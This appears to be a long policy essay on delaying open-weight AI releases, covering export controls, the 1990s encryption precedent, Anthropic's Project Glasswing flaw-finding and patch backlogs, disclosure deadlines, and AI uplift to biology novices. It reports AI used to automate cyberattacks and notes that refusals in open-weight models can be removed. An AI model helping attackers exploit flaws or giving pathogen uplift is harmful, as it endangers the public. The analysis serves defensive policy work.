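US export law has a large exception for information that anyone can obtain. In January 2025, the Biden administration added a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it covered only closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the control exempted any "published" model, meaning one that the public could get and freely pass on. A company would have needed a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but not to post the same weights online for everyone. Reddie's practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. The government never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

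Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, and governments have more of these before a model's weights are published than after. Before publication, a government can restrict access to the chips that a follower needs, the hosted models it might copy from, and any weights still on a company's servers. After publication, it can act only against the companies that develop or host the model. Sharma writes that US officials reportedly considered adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, or making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Either measure might hurt Moonshot's business and discourage future releases, but neither would take the weights away from a criminal who had already downloaded them.

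A licence requirement for publishing the weights of American models would take effect early enough to lengthen the gap, but it would have serious drawbacks. An essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and that export controls would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

A licence requirement might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that forbid publishing something without the government's permission. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they still regard limits on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but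 recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. Those protections usually include quick decisions and access to a court, so a legally safe system would probably suit delays of weeks or months better than an indefinite ban.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict software that people can copy for free. Until 1996, it classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only with weak 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a French researcher took eight days to break one using spare computers.

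Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing.

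The controls failed to keep encryption from people determined to have it, but they delayed its ordinary use. For much of the decade, people outside the United States who downloaded a standard American web browser got a version with weaker encryption. The controls also did lasting damage, because software continued to support the old export-grade encryption. In 2015, 15 years after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on it.

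Opponents of restricting AI often cite this history, which is a good guide to what happens after publication but a poorer one to what a government can do beforehand. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics on an ordinary computer, but training a Mythos-class model takes thousands of scarce chips, which officials can count and whose sale they can block.

The legal comparison with encryption is also imperfect. Courts came to see source code as speech partly because programmers read and discuss it, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. Encryption mainly protects its users, so its spread made most of them safer, whereas a hacking model helps whoever runs it, including attackers. Encryption controls were meant to preserve the government's ability to read messages for as long as possible, while a restriction on a hacking model could succeed even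 if it lasted only six months, provided that defenders used that time.

The delay to ordinary users is the hardest part of the 1990s encryption precedent to repeat. Most people then used whatever encryption came with their browser, so controlling a few American companies affected millions of users. Today, an attacker who wants an open-weight model can download the full version directly from a Chinese developer.

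## Whether defenders get ahead of attackers during the gap

A delay protects people only if defenders fix flaws before it ends. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, is the largest test so far of whether they do. In the almost seven months before an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview, large companies found and fixed flaws in their own code faster than they ever had before. But the maintainers of open-source software, which most of those companies also depend on, had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

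### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Five things have to happen before a software flaw stops being a danger to, say, a hospital. Somebody finds the flaw, and somebody verifies that it is real and works out how serious it is. The finder then discloses it, usually in private, to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Finally, the hospital installs the patch.

Finding software flaws is the step AI speeds up most, because a computer can do nearly all of it. A company can run many copies of a model at once, each reading a different piece of code and testing guesses about where it might break. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

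The next steps need people who know the program. A model may find a real error in code that no attacker could reach, and often only a maintainer can tell. Models can also help write patches, but people still have to test them.

Installing patches is often the slowest step. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a 2024 survey about industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, water plants and factories. Only 15% of the organisations applied patches at least monthly. Almost half said they lacked the staff or expertise, and almost half worried about stopping operations. Organisations typically take three months to patch a flaw even when attackers are already using it, the credit rating agency Moody's found, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026.

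Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox this way. Anyone who hasn't installed a patch is therefore in more danger once it is released. If AI speeds up finding and patching flaws but installation stays slow, more people will spend more of their time exposed to such attacks.

### What companies found in their own code

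Anthropic reported in May that most of Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had each found hundreds of flaws rated "high" or "critical", the top two of four severity levels, within a month. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

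Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This result is especially useful evidence because Mozilla also fixed the flaws.

By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Most were presumably in the partners' own products, since Anthropic had by then reviewed only about 6,000 of its findings in open-source software. Outsiders can't check the 129,000 figure because, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's public record doesn't include the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software.

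There are indirect signs that these companies are patching more. In May, a new release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security (October 2026).

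### What Anthropic found in open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the unchecked ones were similar, the search had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

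Anthropic had reported far fewer flaws to the maintainers who could fix them. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious ones, and another 827 confirmed ones had yet to be reported. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably released fixes that Anthropic missed because they weren't announced. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

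If the first explanation is right, many more patches should have arrived after the 90 days ended. Comparing the May and November totals for flaws of every severity would test this. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November totals.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
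|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | no comparable figure | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | no comparable figure | 202 | 217 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But nearly nine in ten still had no known patch in November, although some of those had been reported only weeks earlier.

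### Disagreement over the results

The ledger figures in the table come from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who has audited Glasswing since April. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 of 26,153 findings (0.8%) as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches at the time. Two months later, his update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reported only 15 more fixes in the ledger and called the result "a staggering failure".

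Anthropic's count of patches is probably more accurate than the ledger's. It includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while the ledger's "fixed" label covers only some of these. VulnCheck's research also suggests the ledger is incomplete. By November it had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed, though a catalogue entry doesn't always mean a patch exists.

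Garrity also divides the fixes by all of Anthropic's suspected flaws. In November, outside firms had not yet reviewed about 83% of them, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Anthropic's 629 patches amount to 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws, which is a better measure of how maintainers are coping. The share of all 37,966 suspected flaws is under 2%, which shows how few of the model's discoveries have made anyone safer so far.

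Garrity is right that Claude overstates the severity of the flaws it finds. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's May figures also support him, since reviewers agreed with Claude's rating only 62.4% of the time. A count of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings is therefore probably too high, and a reader could reasonably cut it by about 40%.

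Garrity also cites a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. He appears to have misread the figure, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The jump shows that Anthropic had counted, and in many cases reported, the same flaw more than once. The 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them are better evidence for his worry.

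The two sides also disagree about false alarms. By November, security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, including previously reported flaws and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic had asked the firms to start with the most serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the unreviewed ones.

Results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggest that skipping human review of security findings moves that work to the maintainer. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received five supposedly confirmed findings in May, of which one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that he had received 45 more. Of the first 34 that curl published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still waiting for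 a verdict. VulnCheck links these findings to OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic launched in October to send willing projects its findings without human review. These results come from only one project, which is a small sample.

Each source has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic sells the models and Claude Security, its scanning product, so it benefits if the flaws look numerous and dangerous. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Garrity's September audit ends with an invitation to try it. Cornelißen, who compared the two sets of figures and noted VulnCheck's interest, runs a small AI scanning service. None of them disputes that AI finds flaws much faster than maintainers fix them.

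In June, security expert Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the details, and publishes the details later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. The method can't show that the flaw was real or serious, and it doesn't cover the partners' findings.

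### Why volunteers are slower than companies

Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers took more than five months to add about 530 patches to Anthropic's count. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These figures aren't strictly comparable, because an "issue" in a company's systems may be as simple as a wrong setting.

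According to Anthropic, this is because a company fixes its own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maintainer agree when to make a flaw public. A company asks for the scan, pays engineers who know the code, and can release the patch when it likes. A volunteer gets an unexpected report from a stranger and has to reproduce the problem, argue about its severity and fix it, often in the evening after another job. The volunteer may also not know who uses the software, which makes it harder to tell whether a patch will break something.

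Money and staff would help with much of this, and better reports might too. Cornelißen's service found 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, checked each one and included proof in its reports. According to the service, maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It averaged eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain the difference, but careful checking may. However, 15 projects is a small group, Cornelißen may have picked ones with responsive maintainers, and the averages don't show that some projects, such as curl, receive dozens of reports.

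### How the backlog grows

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's totals rose by 3,491 reported flaws and 532 patches, or roughly 650 reports and 100 patches a month. If maintainers start with no open reports, receive *d* a month and patch *p* of them, then (*d* − *p*) × *t* are still open after *t* months. At these rates, the low and high ends of AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking give the following backlogs.

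| | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,600 | 4,550 |
| Patched | 400 | 700 |
| Still open | 2,200 | 3,850 |

The real backlog was a little larger, because Anthropic had begun searching before April. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. Two days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to clear 3,850 flaws, even if they received no new reports. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But that average can include only flaws already patched, which in May were necessarily the ones patched quickly.

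Maintainers added about 100 patches a month both before and after early September, even though the total number of flaws Anthropic had reported more than tripled over the whole period. This suggests that maintainers' capacity limits the rate of patching, and that sending more reports to the same maintainers achieves little.

The example is rough because some of the reports are false alarms or describe flaws that maintainers have good reason to leave alone, and because Anthropic removed duplicates from its later totals. If only half the reports needed a patch, 1,575 flaws would remain open after seven months. If every report needed a patch but maintainers worked three times as fast, 2,450 would remain, and with both changes, 175 would. Better checking and more help for maintainers could therefore nearly eliminate the backlog, but neither would be enough alone.

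At these rates, a longer gap makes the backlog bigger but still helps defenders. The flaws were in the software before anyone looked for them, and three more months would allow another 300 patches before attackers got an equivalent model. An unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous when somebody else finds it or the report leaks. If attackers independently found just 1% of the unpatched flaws each month, they would find about 38 a month from a backlog of 3,850.

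### What attackers have done so far

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers use has held at 1.4% while the total doubled, they are using about twice as many as they did a year earlier: 1.4% of 50,000 is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The figures don't measure how much damage each flaw caused or indicate whether AI helped the attackers, who may simply have had a longer list to choose from.

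VulnCheck knows of only two flaws that attackers have exploited among the 442 that Anthropic found, compared with about six expected at the general rate. One of the two was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

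Attackers have become faster at exploiting flaws once they are public. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's publication to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The fall is probably real, but these averages may exaggerate it, because recent flaws that will take years to be exploited aren't in the data yet. Even if the true average were several weeks, it would be shorter than the three months organisations typically take to patch.

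AI carried out much of the work in at least two well-documented attacks. In 2025, hackers working for the Chinese state used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of an operation. In early 2026, one person reportedly used AI to attack nine Mexican government organisations, taking over hundreds of internal servers in under two months and stealing hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Both attackers used models weaker than Mythos Preview, which suggests that the targets' poor security mattered at least as much as the models' ability to find new flaws.

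Documented cases probably understate how much attackers use AI. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on eight months of operations in which people tried to use Claude for attacks, but a developer can observe only the use of its own service. Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that one person with a private open-weight model could manage a team of hacking agents unobserved.

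Experts expected attackers to have the advantage at first. CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* describes an April report by the security groups Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP, with contributions from several former US cybersecurity officials. The groups thought organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers can adopt AI without testing patches or getting approval from several departments.

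In AISI's tests that month, Mythos Preview also narrowed the difference between what amateurs and moderately skilled hackers could do. It solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. These results show what attackers could do with such a model. No corresponding wave of attacks had been publicly recorded by the end of November, but a comparable model had been available for attackers to download for less than four weeks.

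### Shorter deadlines and hurried patches

Security researchers have traditionally given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. In November, Anthropic said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that this assumption no longer holds, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise.

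Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds a given flaw. The chance that it stays private is then 90% over 30 days but only 73% over 90. A shorter disclosure deadline therefore makes sense if it leads maintainers to fix the flaw sooner. If they can't, the shorter deadline makes the flaw public before it is fixed, when attackers might not have found it on their own.

Anthropic has tried to limit this risk. It will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as systems in critical infrastructure, and the new rules don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. It also says it sends a patch or workaround with its reports where it can. But some serious flaws are already past the old 90-day deadline, and Anthropic plans to publish them after giving their maintainers 30 more days. This will test whether deadlines get overloaded volunteers to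 fix flaws faster, and the people who run the affected software will bear most of the risk.

Rushing out updates is also risky, as the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 showed. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no sign of a cyberattack or a common cause. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The only outage with a documented link to hurried patching is the National Security Agency's, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

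One confirmed case in a week of unrelated failures is weak evidence that faster patching causes many outages, but it helps explain why hospitals and power companies hesitate to patch quickly. An operator that installs every patch as soon as it is released runs a small risk each time of shutting down its own systems, and AI has greatly increased the number of patches.

### The comparison with fuzzers

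Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Anthropic compares AI models with fuzzers, the automated bug-finding tools that ended up favouring defenders. It expects models like Mythos Preview to do the same in the long run, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release their software. It warns that the period before then, when AI finds flaws quickly but people patch them slowly, "presents new risks".

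The long-run argument is plausible because a developer gets to search first. If a company scans every change before release and catches nine in ten of the flaws that an attacker's model could find, only one in ten is left for the attacker. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic modelled partly on Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, is meant to make such scans routine. The advantage is greatest during a gap, when the developer's model is also better than the attacker's.

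Widespread searching could also make secret flaws less valuable. Governments save flaws that nobody else knows about for attacks on well-protected targets. If many people search the same code, somebody is more likely to find such a flaw and report it. IAPS adds that a state with enough computing power could search a target's software whenever it needed a new flaw, so widespread searching would help more against small groups than against major powers.

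AI differs from fuzzers in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Models can write attacks that used to take an expert days or weeks, so defenders have less time after each discovery. But models can also explain a flaw and propose a patch, which a fuzzer can't. Which difference matters more depends on whether anyone is available to review and install the patch.

Scanning new code also does nothing about the flaws already in old systems. Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, says that AI tools have done well by searching places that defenders stopped checking a decade ago, such as forgotten firmware and routers whose makers have gone out of business. Nobody will write patches for many of these devices, however long the gap lasts.

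So far, the comparison holds best for products like Firefox, whose maker employs the people who fix it and can send updates straight to users. For such products, the long run may already have begun. The comparison holds much less well for open-source components that a few volunteers maintain, and worst for industrial equipment. A water company that installs patches once a quarter can do so only two or three times in a seven-month gap, and only for flaws that someone else has already fixed.

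## Biological capabilities, where no software patch exists

Giving defenders early access to a model achieves less in biology than in software. A model that finds a software flaw can often help fix it, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't also produce the defenses against it. People have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute vaccines, stockpile masks and set rules about who may order DNA, and most of that work happens in laboratories, factories and legislatures.

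How much this matters depends on how much models help an attacker, how soon open-weight models offer the same help, and how long the defences take to put in place.

### How much models help novices

The largest laboratory trial so far found little benefit from the models of mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with almost no laboratory experience over eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Neither group received any training beyond lab safety. Working with a harmless virus, participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

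Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect may therefore be anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

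The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion because far fewer people succeeded than its designers expected. They had assumed 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in 2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

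A later reanalysis suggests that bad advice held people back, as well as a lack of practical skill. For one task, the original coding showed that 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials but only 12 finished, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41% instead of 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can know how many of the misled participants would have succeeded with better advice.

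Models help novices much more with written and computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. AI made no clear difference on one test where everyone received the key scientific paper, so part of its value may come from finding information. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus, though writing such a plan falls far short of carrying it out.

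Newer models are clearly stronger on such tests. In April 2026, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on its written tests, though results on longer tasks were less conclusive. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tests have become too easy to be informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

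These results don't establish how much a 2026 model would help a beginner in a laboratory, and a trial to find out would be slow. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its results came out six months after the last session. If open-weight models lag about as much in biology as in hacking, anyone could have downloaded equivalents of the tested models by then.

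### What open-weight models can do, and what they refuse

There is less public evidence on that lag for biology than for hacking. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, offers one useful comparison. It tested whether coding agents could rebuild part of what each of three specialised tools does. The tools are ordinary ones that researchers use to design proteins and other molecules. The agents were given published descriptions of the tools, the original training data and 12 hours on one graphics chip.

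When AI agents tried to rebuild a well-known protein-design tool from the full paper, the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 92% of the original's score. That was about level with one leading closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol (90.5%), and well behind another, Claude Opus 5 (109.5%). Every agent matched a simpler tool whose developer had never released its code, but none clearly rebuilt the most complex of the three tools. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average. The scores cover one function of each tool, and the agents may have remembered some of the public code from training.

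Open-weight models also refuse less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model answered, but did not check whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covered 52 models. The most cautious refused almost every dangerous question, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half, and users can remove even those refusals.

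Some developers test for biological risk before they publish a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with 12 open ones and rates the new model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited". A judgement of marginal risk like this one can show that one more release adds little risk, but not that the models already available are safe.

### How long the defences take

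Toner suggests four preparations for biological threats: screening of DNA orders and other key supplies, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She gives no schedule, so the times below are rough estimates based mostly on what governments and companies managed during and after the Covid-19 pandemic. The middle column uses seven months, about the length of the gap in availability of hacking capabilities that began with Mythos Preview.

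| Defence | Possible within seven months | Realistic time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Better software for screening DNA orders | An update that recognises AI-designed sequences | A few months |
| A legal duty to screen every order | A draft rule | 2 to 3 years, longer across borders |
| Surveillance that can spot unknown pathogens | More sites in existing networks | 2 to 3 years |
| Protective equipment for essential workers | A first large purchase | 1 to 2 years |
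| A vaccine against one new pathogen | Early trials, once scientists have the pathogen's genome | About 1 year, and another to supply most people |
| Broad-spectrum drugs and vaccines | Laboratory work or one small trial | 5 to 10 years or more |

Screening software is the closest thing biology has to a patch. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it looks unfamiliar. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs that their makers had recently updated to catch such redesigns. Two reliably caught even short fragments without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two.

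Getting every supplier to use such software takes much longer. President Biden ordered a US screening framework in October 2023. It was due to apply to federally funded buyers about 18 months later, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that two senators from different parties introduced a biosecurity bill in February 2026. A national law would still not cover foreign suppliers, and an attacker needs to find only one careless supplier.

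Surveillance can grow fairly quickly where a network already exists. The US government began a national programme to test wastewater in September 2020 and had more than 400 sites by February 2022. Those sites looked for known viruses. Finding an unknown one means sequencing much more of the genetic material in each sample, at enough sites to catch an outbreak early. Even then, researchers have to work out what the pathogen does before they can design a treatment. LatchBio, which sells software for biological data, describes working this out as the bottleneck.

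Masks and respirators work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, but they have to be made in advance. 3M roughly quadrupled its US output of N95 masks during 2020, to about 95 million a month. If 50 million essential workers each used one a day, they would need 1.5 billion a month, about 16 times that output. Reusable respirators would reduce the shortfall, since one can last for months. A government could buy them without waiting for a scientific advance.

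Vaccines take longest because they must go through human trials. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine just under 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that speed depended on years of earlier research. A vaccine developed before an outbreak would have to cover many possible pathogens. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) describes a vaccine designed with AI against a range of coronaviruses. It appeared safe and produced an immune response in a phase I trial, the first and smallest stage of human testing. The larger trials that follow usually take several more years.

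Only the software update fits comfortably into seven months. But Toner's adaptation buffer starts with a clear forecast, and OpenAI gave one for known biological threats in February 2025, almost two years ago. That was enough time to stock respirators and perhaps to pass a screening law. An early warning is therefore more useful in biology than in software, if somebody acts on it. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Lee (2026) notes that no existing mechanism links protective measures to specific advances in AI, and proposes agreeing in advance which capabilities should trigger which responses. For slow defences, the trigger would have to come years before the danger.

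### Excluding data and vetting users

Developers can also try to limit what the models themselves can do. This is most practical for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to partly undo the exclusion in a weekend. The model's improvement on viruses outside the new training data was not statistically significant, and other public models already did better, so the three judged the risk low. Leaving data out gives little lasting protection when the data is public, as with the cyberattack material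 that Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Unpublished data is easier to protect. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model, cost about $1 million to train and might cost $50,000 today. The database it was trained on took decades of experiments and cost about $12 billion. Copying the training method is far cheaper than repeating the experiments, so vetting people who want new datasets on dangerous pathogens could delay some capabilities for much longer than restricting the models could. Righetti and colleagues aren't sure, though, how often data is what limits these capabilities.

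Developers can also manage access to the finished tool. NTI found in interviews that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites and APIs, which let many researchers use the tool without access to its weights or data. Keeping the weights private may also mean that outsiders know less about what the most capable tools can do.

The ReproBAIT results weaken the case for this approach, because agents matched the unreleased tool even when the abstract was the only part of its paper they had. However, they also had the original training data, so a developer that wants to control access may have to protect the data as well as the code, and be more careful about what it publishes.

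Many developers release biological models without testing their safety. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 2.5% of releases had any. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that such tests include versions deliberately retrained for harm, which matters most for open-weight models.

### Whether physical barriers already give enough time

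Some people think laboratory work is already difficult enough to provide the delay that others want from restriction. An attacker needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as instructions. The 2025 trial gave participants the laboratory and materials, but over 90% still failed to complete the core tasks. Automation hasn't removed the need for people either. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents plan and run experiments on DNA. Humans built it, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed, and its demonstrations involved no cells or animals.

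Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on the need for hands-on skill to prevent misuse. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques alone in weeks, and how to run a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. If they are right, physical barriers add months rather than years to the gap.

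The trial gives each side some support. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, so individual skills can be learned quickly. Very few completed the whole sequence, so combining those skills is much harder, but five people did it with only the internet, in a laboratory someone else had equipped. A barrier that stops 19 in 20 novices makes any one of them unlikely to succeed, but it is much less reassuring if many people try or if an attacker already has training.

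### The case for a longer restriction

The benefit of delaying access to hacking capabilities comes mostly from what defenders do with the time, but delaying access to biological capabilities may help even if defenders do nothing, because the risk of a catastrophe is lower while the capability is unavailable. If Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 expected deaths a year is right, a six-month delay would save 50,000 lives in expectation, even without any new defenses. If the guess is ten times too high, the delay would still save 5,000.

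Defenders also lose less by waiting for general access. A software company needs the restricted model to find flaws in its code, but a government can stockpile masks, monitor wastewater and screen DNA orders without it. Vaccine researchers are an exception, because the capabilities that help them design treatments overlap with those that worry biosecurity specialists. Many of these researchers can use the model through vetted access while the restriction lasts.

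These are good reasons to want a longer restriction, but they don't make one easier to enforce. General-purpose models learn biology along with the rest of science, and governments can slow followers by only months. Restricting specialised models and unpublished pathogen data has a better chance of delaying followers for years, because they would have to repeat expensive experiments. DNA suppliers can keep checking their customers after the weights are public, so screening is worth paying for however long the restriction lasts.

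## Who bears the cost of restricted access

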